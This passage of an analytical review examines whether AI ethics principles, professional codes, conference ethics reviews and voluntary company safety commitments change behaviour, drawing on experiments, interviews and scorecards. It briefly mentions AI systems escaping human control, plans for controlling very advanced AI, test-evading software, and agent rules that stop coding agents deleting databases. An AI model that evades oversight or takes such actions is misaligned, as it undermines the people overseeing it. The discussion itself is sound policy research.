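- **Institutional resilience:** if a company's internal safety arrangements collapse, nothing takes their place.

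He rates the commitments as "strained" on the other two. One is whether someone can correct or stop a dangerous system. Companies can do this, but nobody can make them. The other is whether the right level of authority makes each decision.

Rost devised the framework and gave all the ratings himself, and he presents the results as hypotheses for others to test. He can't tell whether the commitments do badly because they are voluntary or because the most advanced models are hard to oversee. Commitments can also fail a test of legitimacy even if the companies keep them, and he acknowledges that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required. A law doesn't guarantee a good result either. He rates the EU's AI Act as "strained" on accountability, partly because many member states were slow to appoint the authorities meant to enforce it.

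### Ethics washing and the delay of law

The claim that principles do harm is the hardest of the three to prove. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) made an early case for it. He credits the phrase "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly emphasised how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. According to Wagner, she avoided any responsibility for this and blamed the British government.

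Wagner was also worried about governments. The European Commission planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply apply the Charter to digital technology. Rights in the Charter are law, whereas a guideline based on them is optional. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not say when it would act. Wagner feared it would act only after companies had violated people's rights often and in public.

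He did not reject ethical frameworks altogether, but proposed six minimum criteria for a serious one, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. He thought DeepMind's ethics work did not meet many of them.

#### The EU expert group

The Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write its guidelines. One of them was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), whose slides for an event at the European Parliament define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By his count, 23 members came from companies and only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an investigation based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group.

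The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

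Other members supported parts of his account. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also thought that industry dominated the group. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had made sure the red lines disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, said it too had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Access Now also receives money from technology companies. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use, was also disappointed.

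But academics, not industry, were behind one of the cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in, and it shrank to a footnote. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna University of Technology, concluded from the work that researchers needed to learn more about how to make AI decisions explainable. In the remarks that Klöver and Fanta report, she did not describe a fight with industry.

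In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. In his slides, he described them as an excellent first step.

#### Whether the guidelines delayed regulation

The interviews are fairly good evidence that industry members weakened the guidelines. They are weaker evidence of ethics washing as Metzinger defined it, which requires an intention to delay or avoid regulation. The most relevant evidence for that is how the group handled its other task, advising the Commission on legislation. It suspended discussions of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time, and the discussions were still on hold when the guidelines came out the following April. Klöver and Fanta point out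 that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

Work on the guidelines therefore delayed work on regulation by at least five months. But the reported cause was a shortage of time rather than a plan by industry, and a pause in an advisory group's work does not necessarily delay the law itself. In February 2020, ten months after the guidelines, the Commission published a White Paper that set out options for regulating AI. Two members of the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, criticised it in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. According to a summary by Franz Markus Peschl, they complained, among other things, that ethics was almost absent from it. The EU's AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring, so one of the deleted red lines returned in a binding form.

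This does not prove that the guidelines did no harm, because we don't know when the EU would have legislated without them. Hagendorff argues that companies' guidelines suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough. This is plausible, but he does not identify a law that failed for this reason. The effect may also differ between countries, since a legislature that is reluctant to regulate is more likely to use the guidelines as an excuse.

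Defenders of soft law argue that it is quicker than legislation, easier to revise, and useful as a basis for later rules. The expert group wrote its guidelines in about nine months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and many of its duties started later. In a field that changes quickly, an imperfect guideline now may be more useful than a good law in five years. Even Metzinger mentions the speed of the technology and the need for adaptable regulation in his slides.

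Flexibility is a weaker argument, because laws can be flexible too. Under a scheme Rost singles out for praise, the maker of an AI medical device can describe in advance how it expects to modify the device. The FDA approves that range of changes once, and the company needs a new review only for changes outside the range. A company that writes its own guideline can also revise it, but without needing anyone else's approval.

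The argument that principles lay the groundwork for law has better support. Lundgren describes how a discussion document from the IEEE became the starting point for several technical standards, which can support regulation. Legislators who begin with an agreed vocabulary and a list of known problems will probably write a better law, but guidelines help in this way only if legislators later pass one.

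Companies that use AI are already subject to some laws. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 that existing laws on discrimination and data protection could do much against discriminatory AI if authorities enforced them effectively. He also saw gaps, such as when a program disadvantages a group that no discrimination law protects. To fill them, he favoured rules for particular sectors over one law for all AI, because the uses of AI vary so much. Existing laws still apply to companies that adopt ethics guidelines, although the guidelines may distract people from demanding enforcement.

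Munn calls principles a "dangerous distraction" for a different reason. He believes they consume money and expertise that could go to better work, such as audits backed by fines and lawsuits. This assumes the resources are fixed and would otherwise have gone to audits, and he gives no figures to support either assumption. Lundgren replies that many guidelines already call for audits, transparency and accountability, so Munn is "knocking on open doors". Lundgren is right about what the guidelines say, but Munn wants audits backed by penalties, which a guideline can recommend but not impose.

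Some critics dismiss the whole subject. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a polemical blog post, alleges that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest projects, as they earlier hired bioethicists. If that is right, medicine is a less reassuring model than Mittelstadt assumed. Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks that such critics and the companies both mistake ethics for a public relations tool or a set of committees, when it is a way of asking which policies are justified. She does not defend ethics boards or self-regulation, so her argument is compatible with Mittelstadt's. Laws also depend on ethics in this sense, because someone has to decide what they should forbid. Metzinger and Bergmann were doing ethics when they drew up their red lines, and a legislator who wanted to ban the same uses of AI would have needed similar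 arguments.

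## Whether ethics codes and reviews change what researchers and engineers do

Based on incentives, one would expect people to ignore an ethics code that is burdensome to follow and that nobody enforces. Critics of AI principles often cite an experiment with the ethics code of the ACM, a computing association, that seems to confirm this.

### The ACM experiment

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version, and could open the full text in another tab.

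Everyone then responded to the same 11 vignettes, short stories that end in a choice. Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on a web forum, on topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, and two resembled well-known scandals. In one vignette, a developer could take the company's code home on a personal drive or stay late to finish the work. Another concerned software that behaves better when it detects an official test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

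The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43 per cent) would have written the test-evading software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not (38 per cent).

The comparison was a demanding test of the code because the control group had also read that the company valued ethics. In an older experiment, business students were less willing to pay a kickback after reading a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour. Both of McNamara's groups received a general appeal of that kind, so if such appeals work, the experiment measured only what the ACM code added. At least 39 of the professionals also knew beforehand that the ACM had a code.

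The samples were also small. With groups of 49 and 56, a difference on one question has to reach roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, even without correcting for the number of questions, which was eleven. The only gap that large was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of professionals with the code and 50 per cent of those without it chose the same option. But one such gap can easily arise by chance among so many comparisons, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for this. The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

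The study by McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, partly because people in the pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss ethical decisions they had made themselves. A code has other uses that a single reading can't test. An employee can point to it when refusing an order, and an employer can base training or discipline on it.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment and several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Emerson Murphy-Hill was more careful in the university's announcement (NC State, 2018). He called it "admirable" for the ACM to maintain a code, and said his team could not find any effect on developers' decisions.

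In the same paper, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them would have written the test-evading software. The counts imply that 12 of the other 44 would have. Students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, so those who follow the news may simply be more cautious, or may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Still, a vivid case of what happened to someone else may influence a developer more than a list of duties does.

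### Newer experiments

In *Effective, but not all the time*, Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues (2021) varied the presentation of a company code while keeping its content constant. The tone was either positive or negative, and the company's executive board had signed some versions. Tone made no difference to what participants said they would do in various business situations. The signature made the code more effective, perhaps because it suggested that the people who decide on promotions had read it.

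Neither experiment observed anyone at work. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Biased Programmers?* by having about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of ethical problems and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then examined 8.2 million of the programs' predictions.

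Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. Codes of ethics mainly address engineers' attitudes, but if the data are the main problem, a well-meaning engineer who can't get better data will probably still build a biased program.

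### Corporate codes in general

Companies had codes of conduct long before anyone wrote AI principles, and researchers have studied them much more. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35 per cent found codes effective, 16 per cent found a weak positive relationship, 33 per cent found no significant relationship, and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

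Much of this spread comes from how the researchers measured success. In 61 per cent of the studies they asked people for their perceptions, and such questionnaires tend to favour codes. In one survey 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but that is weak evidence that anyone obeyed it. Experiments on students tend to give less favourable results. Kaptein and Schwartz consider it simplistic to test people immediately after they read a code, as the ACM experiment did.

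Only four of the 79 studies used reasonably objective records of conduct. One compared 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found that codes had a slight but statistically insignificant effect. Another followed Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent in the six months after the airport introduced a code. But a before-and-after comparison of one organisation can't rule out other causes, such as better weather or new drivers.

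As the manufacturers illustrate, a company that expects legal trouble has a good reason to adopt a code, so codes may be common among companies that behave badly even if the codes help. Codes can also look more effective than they are, because a company careful enough to write one may already have been careful in other respects. The quality of codes also varies widely. *Quality matters*, from Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, found that 189 of the FTSE 350 companies had a publicly available code, and only 108 of those codes met the institute's standard for a good one.

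#### What the pooled results show

Combining the results of many studies statistically, in a meta-analysis, should give a clearer answer. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) combined 36 studies from before 2004. People in organisations with codes behaved more ethically by 0.20 standard deviations, a small difference. The median person with a code would rank above about 58% of people without one. The difference in what people said they would do was slightly larger, at 0.28.

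But 73 per cent of her studies compared organisations that already had codes with organisations that did not, and 86.5 per cent relied on people's reports about conduct. Her results also conflict with *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010). As Kotzian and colleagues summarise it, merely having a code was associated with less ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcing the code was associated with more ethical ones.

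The limited evidence on enforcement mostly suggests that it makes codes more effective. In one exercise with students, codes affected decisions only when they carried sanctions. Schell-Busey found that enforcement had positive effects on what individuals judged right (in only four studies) and what they said they would do (in only three), but neither effect was statistically significant. Two further studies found a small but significant link between enforcement and companies' conduct, as reported by their employees. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of how individuals respond to enforcement, also warns that the case for strong enforcement depends on a limited number of studies.

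Managers seem to matter at least as much as a code's text. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed at work. The share explained rose to 32 per cent when the model also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of daily work.

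A 1982 experiment shows how a manager can override a code. In the experiment, a boss made a calculation error that turned a project with no profit into a very profitable one, then told a subordinate to sign the wrong figures and destroy the right ones. Some participants learned that the company's code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior, while the others learned that the code did not cover such cases. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. The original researchers concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code.

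### What engineers and ethics staff report

The newest evidence on engineers comes from the text files of instructions that programmers who use AI coding agents usually keep alongside a project's code. *Ethics by Configuration* (October 2026) analysed 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Statements related to an AI ethics principle appeared in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability.

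The researchers also read 702 passages closely. "Accountability" mostly meant that the agent must stop and ask a person for approval, and less often that someone must review its output. "Fairness" mainly meant accessibility for disabled users and adaptation to different languages and regions. None of the passages dealt with discrimination, the main subject of fairness research since COMPAS.

These rules mostly protect people who work on the software. One line of text may stop an agent from deleting a database, which would hurt the engineer the same day, whereas fixing a biased hiring program may take months and would help applicants the engineer will never meet. Engineers therefore seem willing to turn a principle into a definite rule when doing so takes little effort and benefits them. The files don't show whether the engineers had ethics in mind or whether the agents obeyed.

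Deadlines are a common obstacle. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners about their priorities at work. Fourteen of the 22 who put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. People who prioritised high quality standards reported significantly less interference. The groups are small and the answers are opinions, but the pattern fits the game in the previous section, in which each developer skips tests to avoid falling behind. Only about a third of respondents said they always knew how their code affected users, so some engineers may also not realise there is anything to object to.

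Teaching ethics does not seem to solve the problem by itself either. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students choose jobs, describes earlier research on students taking a computing ethics course in the American Midwest. Few of them referred to the theories they had been taught when they made decisions. The paper also discusses "ethical fading", in which people make unethical choices while believing they are keeping to their principles. For instance, a team might describe secretly tracking users as "improving engagement" and repeat small steps like this until none seems worth discussing.

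In a 2023 paper, *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues studied what happens when engineers notice an ethical problem. They surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses of their work and whether their industry should exist. Many had tried to act on these concerns, but their employers' incentives and their own insecure position limited what they could achieve. Someone whose visa depends on the job, for example, takes a much greater risk by refusing a task. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, so Widder and colleagues argue that engineers need collective power more than help spotting ethical problems.

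Companies' own ethics staff describe similar difficulties. For another 2023 paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles: product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. A specialist might spend a year persuading a product manager to test for bias, only for the manager to move to another team. Those who kept raising problems also took a personal risk. The best-known example is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

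Bogdana Rakova and colleagues had heard much the same in interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, published in 2021. Organisations often acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Wilfley and colleagues mention other interview studies in which ethics staff treated responsibility as a process to manage, and practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had taken responsibility away from them.

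People with a grievance may be more willing to give interviews, and none of these studies can show how often companies overrule their staff. But the interviews suggest why the ACM code might fail even with developers who agree with it. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that engineers usually don't decide whether a company should build a product. They describe codes as "barely able to provide normative orientation" in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and would rather train engineers to deliberate about ethical questions. Such training could improve the decisions engineers already control, but it would not give them authority over any others.

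### Making reflection compulsory

AI researchers have also set rules for themselves, some more binding than others. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to their work could say so. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely for a poor statement, but they could flag ethical concerns about the research.

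The conference sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics reviewers and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted another seven on conditions, which in some cases included removing a problematic dataset. Several authors had to change their work, but they were a tiny fraction of those who submitted papers that year. Nearly everyone else only had to write a paragraph to comply with the rule. The ethics review, which could block publication, was the effective part.

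In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. They may answer "no" and explain why. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected and analysed the 2020 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. The statements can't show whether writing them changed anyone's research, because most authors wrote them after finishing the work.

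Stanford University moved the review earlier, to the funding stage. Under its Ethics and Society Review, applicants to an AI grant programme had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read each statement and could ask for changes. The university released the grant only after the researchers had completed the process.

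Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who created the review, reported on its first year, which covered 41 proposals, in *Ethics and society review*. Among the researchers who answered their survey, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true share whose designs were influenced could plausibly be anywhere between 37 and 77 per cent. The researchers also had some reason to answer favourably, because the people surveying them ran the process that controlled their funding.

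Behaviour appears to have changed more where compulsion was stronger. Reading the ACM code carried no consequence and had no detectable effect. The NeurIPS rule produced thousands of statements, but the documented changes to research came from the few cases where the conference withheld acceptance or made it conditional. At Stanford, where every grant depended on the review, over half of respondents reported a change. This pattern is roughly consistent with the studies of sanctions in companies.

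The comparison is loose because the ACM experiment measured choices in imaginary situations, NeurIPS recorded decisions about papers, and Stanford asked researchers for their opinions. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Changing a plan in a grant proposal is much easier than redoing a finished study, so Stanford's applicants had less reason to resist. The panel's advice might also have helped them even if the panel had no power over funding. To separate the effect of advice from the effect of control over funding, a university could randomly assign some proposals to a panel that controls funding and others to a panel that can only advise, then have outsiders who don't know which panel reviewed each project compare the finished work.

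## Whether companies do what they have promised governments

Stanford's panel could withhold a grant until researchers had met its conditions. Governments that obtained promises from AI companies set up nothing similar, so academics and non-profit organisations have done some of the checking. They turn each promise into a list of questions, look for evidence that a company has done what it said, and publish the results as a scorecard.

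### How to score a promise

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and security policies, and did not use leaks or press reports.

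The third commitment, for example, concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) asks companies to keep unreleased weights in "an appropriately secure environment", run a programme to detect threats from insiders, and give access only to staff whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues made each of these three measures an indicator.

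Anthropic earned the first point because it had described its security measures, which include controls that require two people. It earned the second because its safety policy mentions an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically mention access to weights. Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. It may well restrict access to its weights, but the researchers gave points only for what they could find in public sources.

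Two trained researchers independently made all 480 judgements (30 indicators for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. This is clearly better than the agreement of about 50 per cent expected if both had awarded half the points at random. They disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments are so vague, and the whole team discussed those cases and settled on a score.

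### The White House commitments

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators) and Apple last with 13 per cent (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
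| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The last figure, with 11 companies at zero, comes from the paper's summary. A detailed table implies 23 per cent and ten zeros. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the table, but the result is poor either way. Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models, so the researchers may have been unsure how to score a promise about weights it doesn't have. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about security could help thieves, but at least one company published enough to meet each of the three indicators.

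The high score for watermarks overstates what companies did. The researchers automatically gave full marks to eight of the 16 companies because they made no models that produce audio or images. Without those 32 points, the overall average would fall from 53 to 50 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, cites a study in which companies did best on watermarks and worst on the security of model weights. A reader could easily take this to mean that most companies had worked hard on watermarks.

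The scoring was too harsh on another commitment. Companies promised either to set up new rewards for people who report flaws or to include AI in their existing reward schemes. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so Adobe got 50 per cent for extending its existing scheme to Firefly, its image generator. If either option had been enough for full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50 per cent instead of 34.

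Some promises were so broad that they were almost impossible to score, such as the companies' commitment to protecting children "generally". Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct undermined the promise, and they doubt that such commitments mean much.

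#### Disclosure and conduct

A score of zero could mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without telling anyone, or had nothing to do because the promise barely applied to it. Scores can also be too high, since nobody inspected the companies to check whether their published claims were true.

Public reporting is the exception, because the companies had promised disclosure itself. All 16 published information about their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published the results of safety evaluations. Security is a weak justification for the other 11, since the commitment already let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

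Some of the 11 may have a better excuse, which is that their promises did not cover the models they were scored on. For the companies that signed in July 2023, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, and for later signatories, only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and a flagship no more powerful than its predecessors might not have been covered.

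Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should have a specific goal and make clear what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Fit the company.** Promises about weights make little sense for a company that trains few models of its own.
- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report after six months on what they had done about each commitment.

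They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but they warn against letting companies assess their own compliance. Salesforce, for example, gave itself credit for its flaw-reporting scheme without stating that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### The Seoul commitments

The main promise from Seoul, to publish a frontier safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, is much easier to check. A company that has published nothing has broken that promise, whatever it may be doing in private.

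METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them. Four companies have joined the original 16 signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 as having published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Another page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are partial cases, as IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and states that all eight had failed to honour their commitment.

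The promise covered risk thresholds and halting development or deployment, as well as publishing a document. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On this reading, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down everything they promised at the summit.

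METR's comparison shows whether a framework contains a threshold, but a threshold can be too vague to be useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, judged each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave low scores overall. It often found the wording too vague to tell whether a company had kept its promises. With a threshold such as "significantly help a novice to make a known biological weapon", for example, the company has to decide how much help is significant.

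The record had improved little by June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework more than a year after the deadline. Some companies with frameworks had meanwhile weakened their pledges to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than whether companies keep their promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4.0 points.

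| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

One clear advantage of the index over the White House study is that its reviewers saw evidence from outside the companies, including press reports, lawsuits and tests of the models themselves. xAI failed on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images, including images of minors.

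The index also shows how a company can keep a promise and still leave a risk unchecked. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model was complete only after "some period of broad internal use". The White House commitment on testing covers public releases, so this timing did not break it. But a model that can attack computer systems may be dangerous as soon as a company's own staff start using it.

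The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, itself campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Two of the seven reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, founded their own organisations, and the one Revanur founded campaigns for AI regulation.

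These two indicators probably make little difference to the grades. They are two of ten indicators in one area, and each area counts for a sixth of a company's grade. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the grade. But reviewers could choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

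The choice of areas matters more. The best grade any company got on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people, was a D+. Without this area, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B−. It is reasonable to grade companies on this, since several are trying to build such systems. But the White House commitments do not require such a plan, so a low grade here is evidence of poor preparation rather than of a broken promise.

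Not answering the institute's survey also affects a company's grade. Five companies answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. Its conduct may fully justify the lower grade, but the reviewers also had less information from the company. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

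### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One scorecard measures only what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average of 37 out of 100 for ten developers in October 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when the researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), the average for 13 companies fell to 40. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

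The fall does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.

The four newcomers can't account for the whole fall. If the other nine companies had still averaged 58, the newcomers would all have needed scores of about zero to bring the overall average down to 40, so the nine must have averaged less than 58. We can't tell from the averages alone whether those nine disclosed less or faced harder questions. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies in both years on the indicators that did not change.

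Companies can also disclose information to governments without publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. A company might therefore give a government more information while its score on a public index falls. This could improve oversight, since officials can see material that would be dangerous to publish, but everyone else would have to trust the officials to use it.

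### What companies would have done anyway

None of these scores shows that a promise changed what a company did. A company that already tested its models thoroughly, then promised to do so and carried on as before, would get full marks even though its promise had changed nothing.

Some evidence suggests that this happened with the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its existing practices. Their search also went back to the start of 2023, so companies could earn points for things they had done before they signed.

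*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes how the Seoul promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies would presumably have kept some kind of framework even without the summit.

The other nine companies are the best evidence that voluntary commitments had some effect. In September 2023 only Anthropic had published a framework. Three companies had one when the Seoul summit met, and 12 had one by the end of 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, probably would not both have published frameworks at about that time if nobody had asked them to.

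Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, seven signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven have frameworks. The other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have none. But two companies are far too few for a control group, and companies that sign may care more about safety to begin with. Laws requiring frameworks were also approaching in 2025, which gave companies another reason to write one.

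Researchers could run a better test by applying the 30 White House indicators to documents from before July 2023 and from a year or two later, both for companies that signed and for similar companies that did not. If signatories improved more, the promises probably helped. Even this test would measure disclosure better than conduct, because companies that have promised to behave well have a new reason to publicize their good behavior.

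A framework can also be useful without immediately changing a company's plans, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. The spread of frameworks is therefore an achievement, but a modest one, because a framework requires little of a company until one of its models crosses a threshold.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new accord at the White House. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left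 questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

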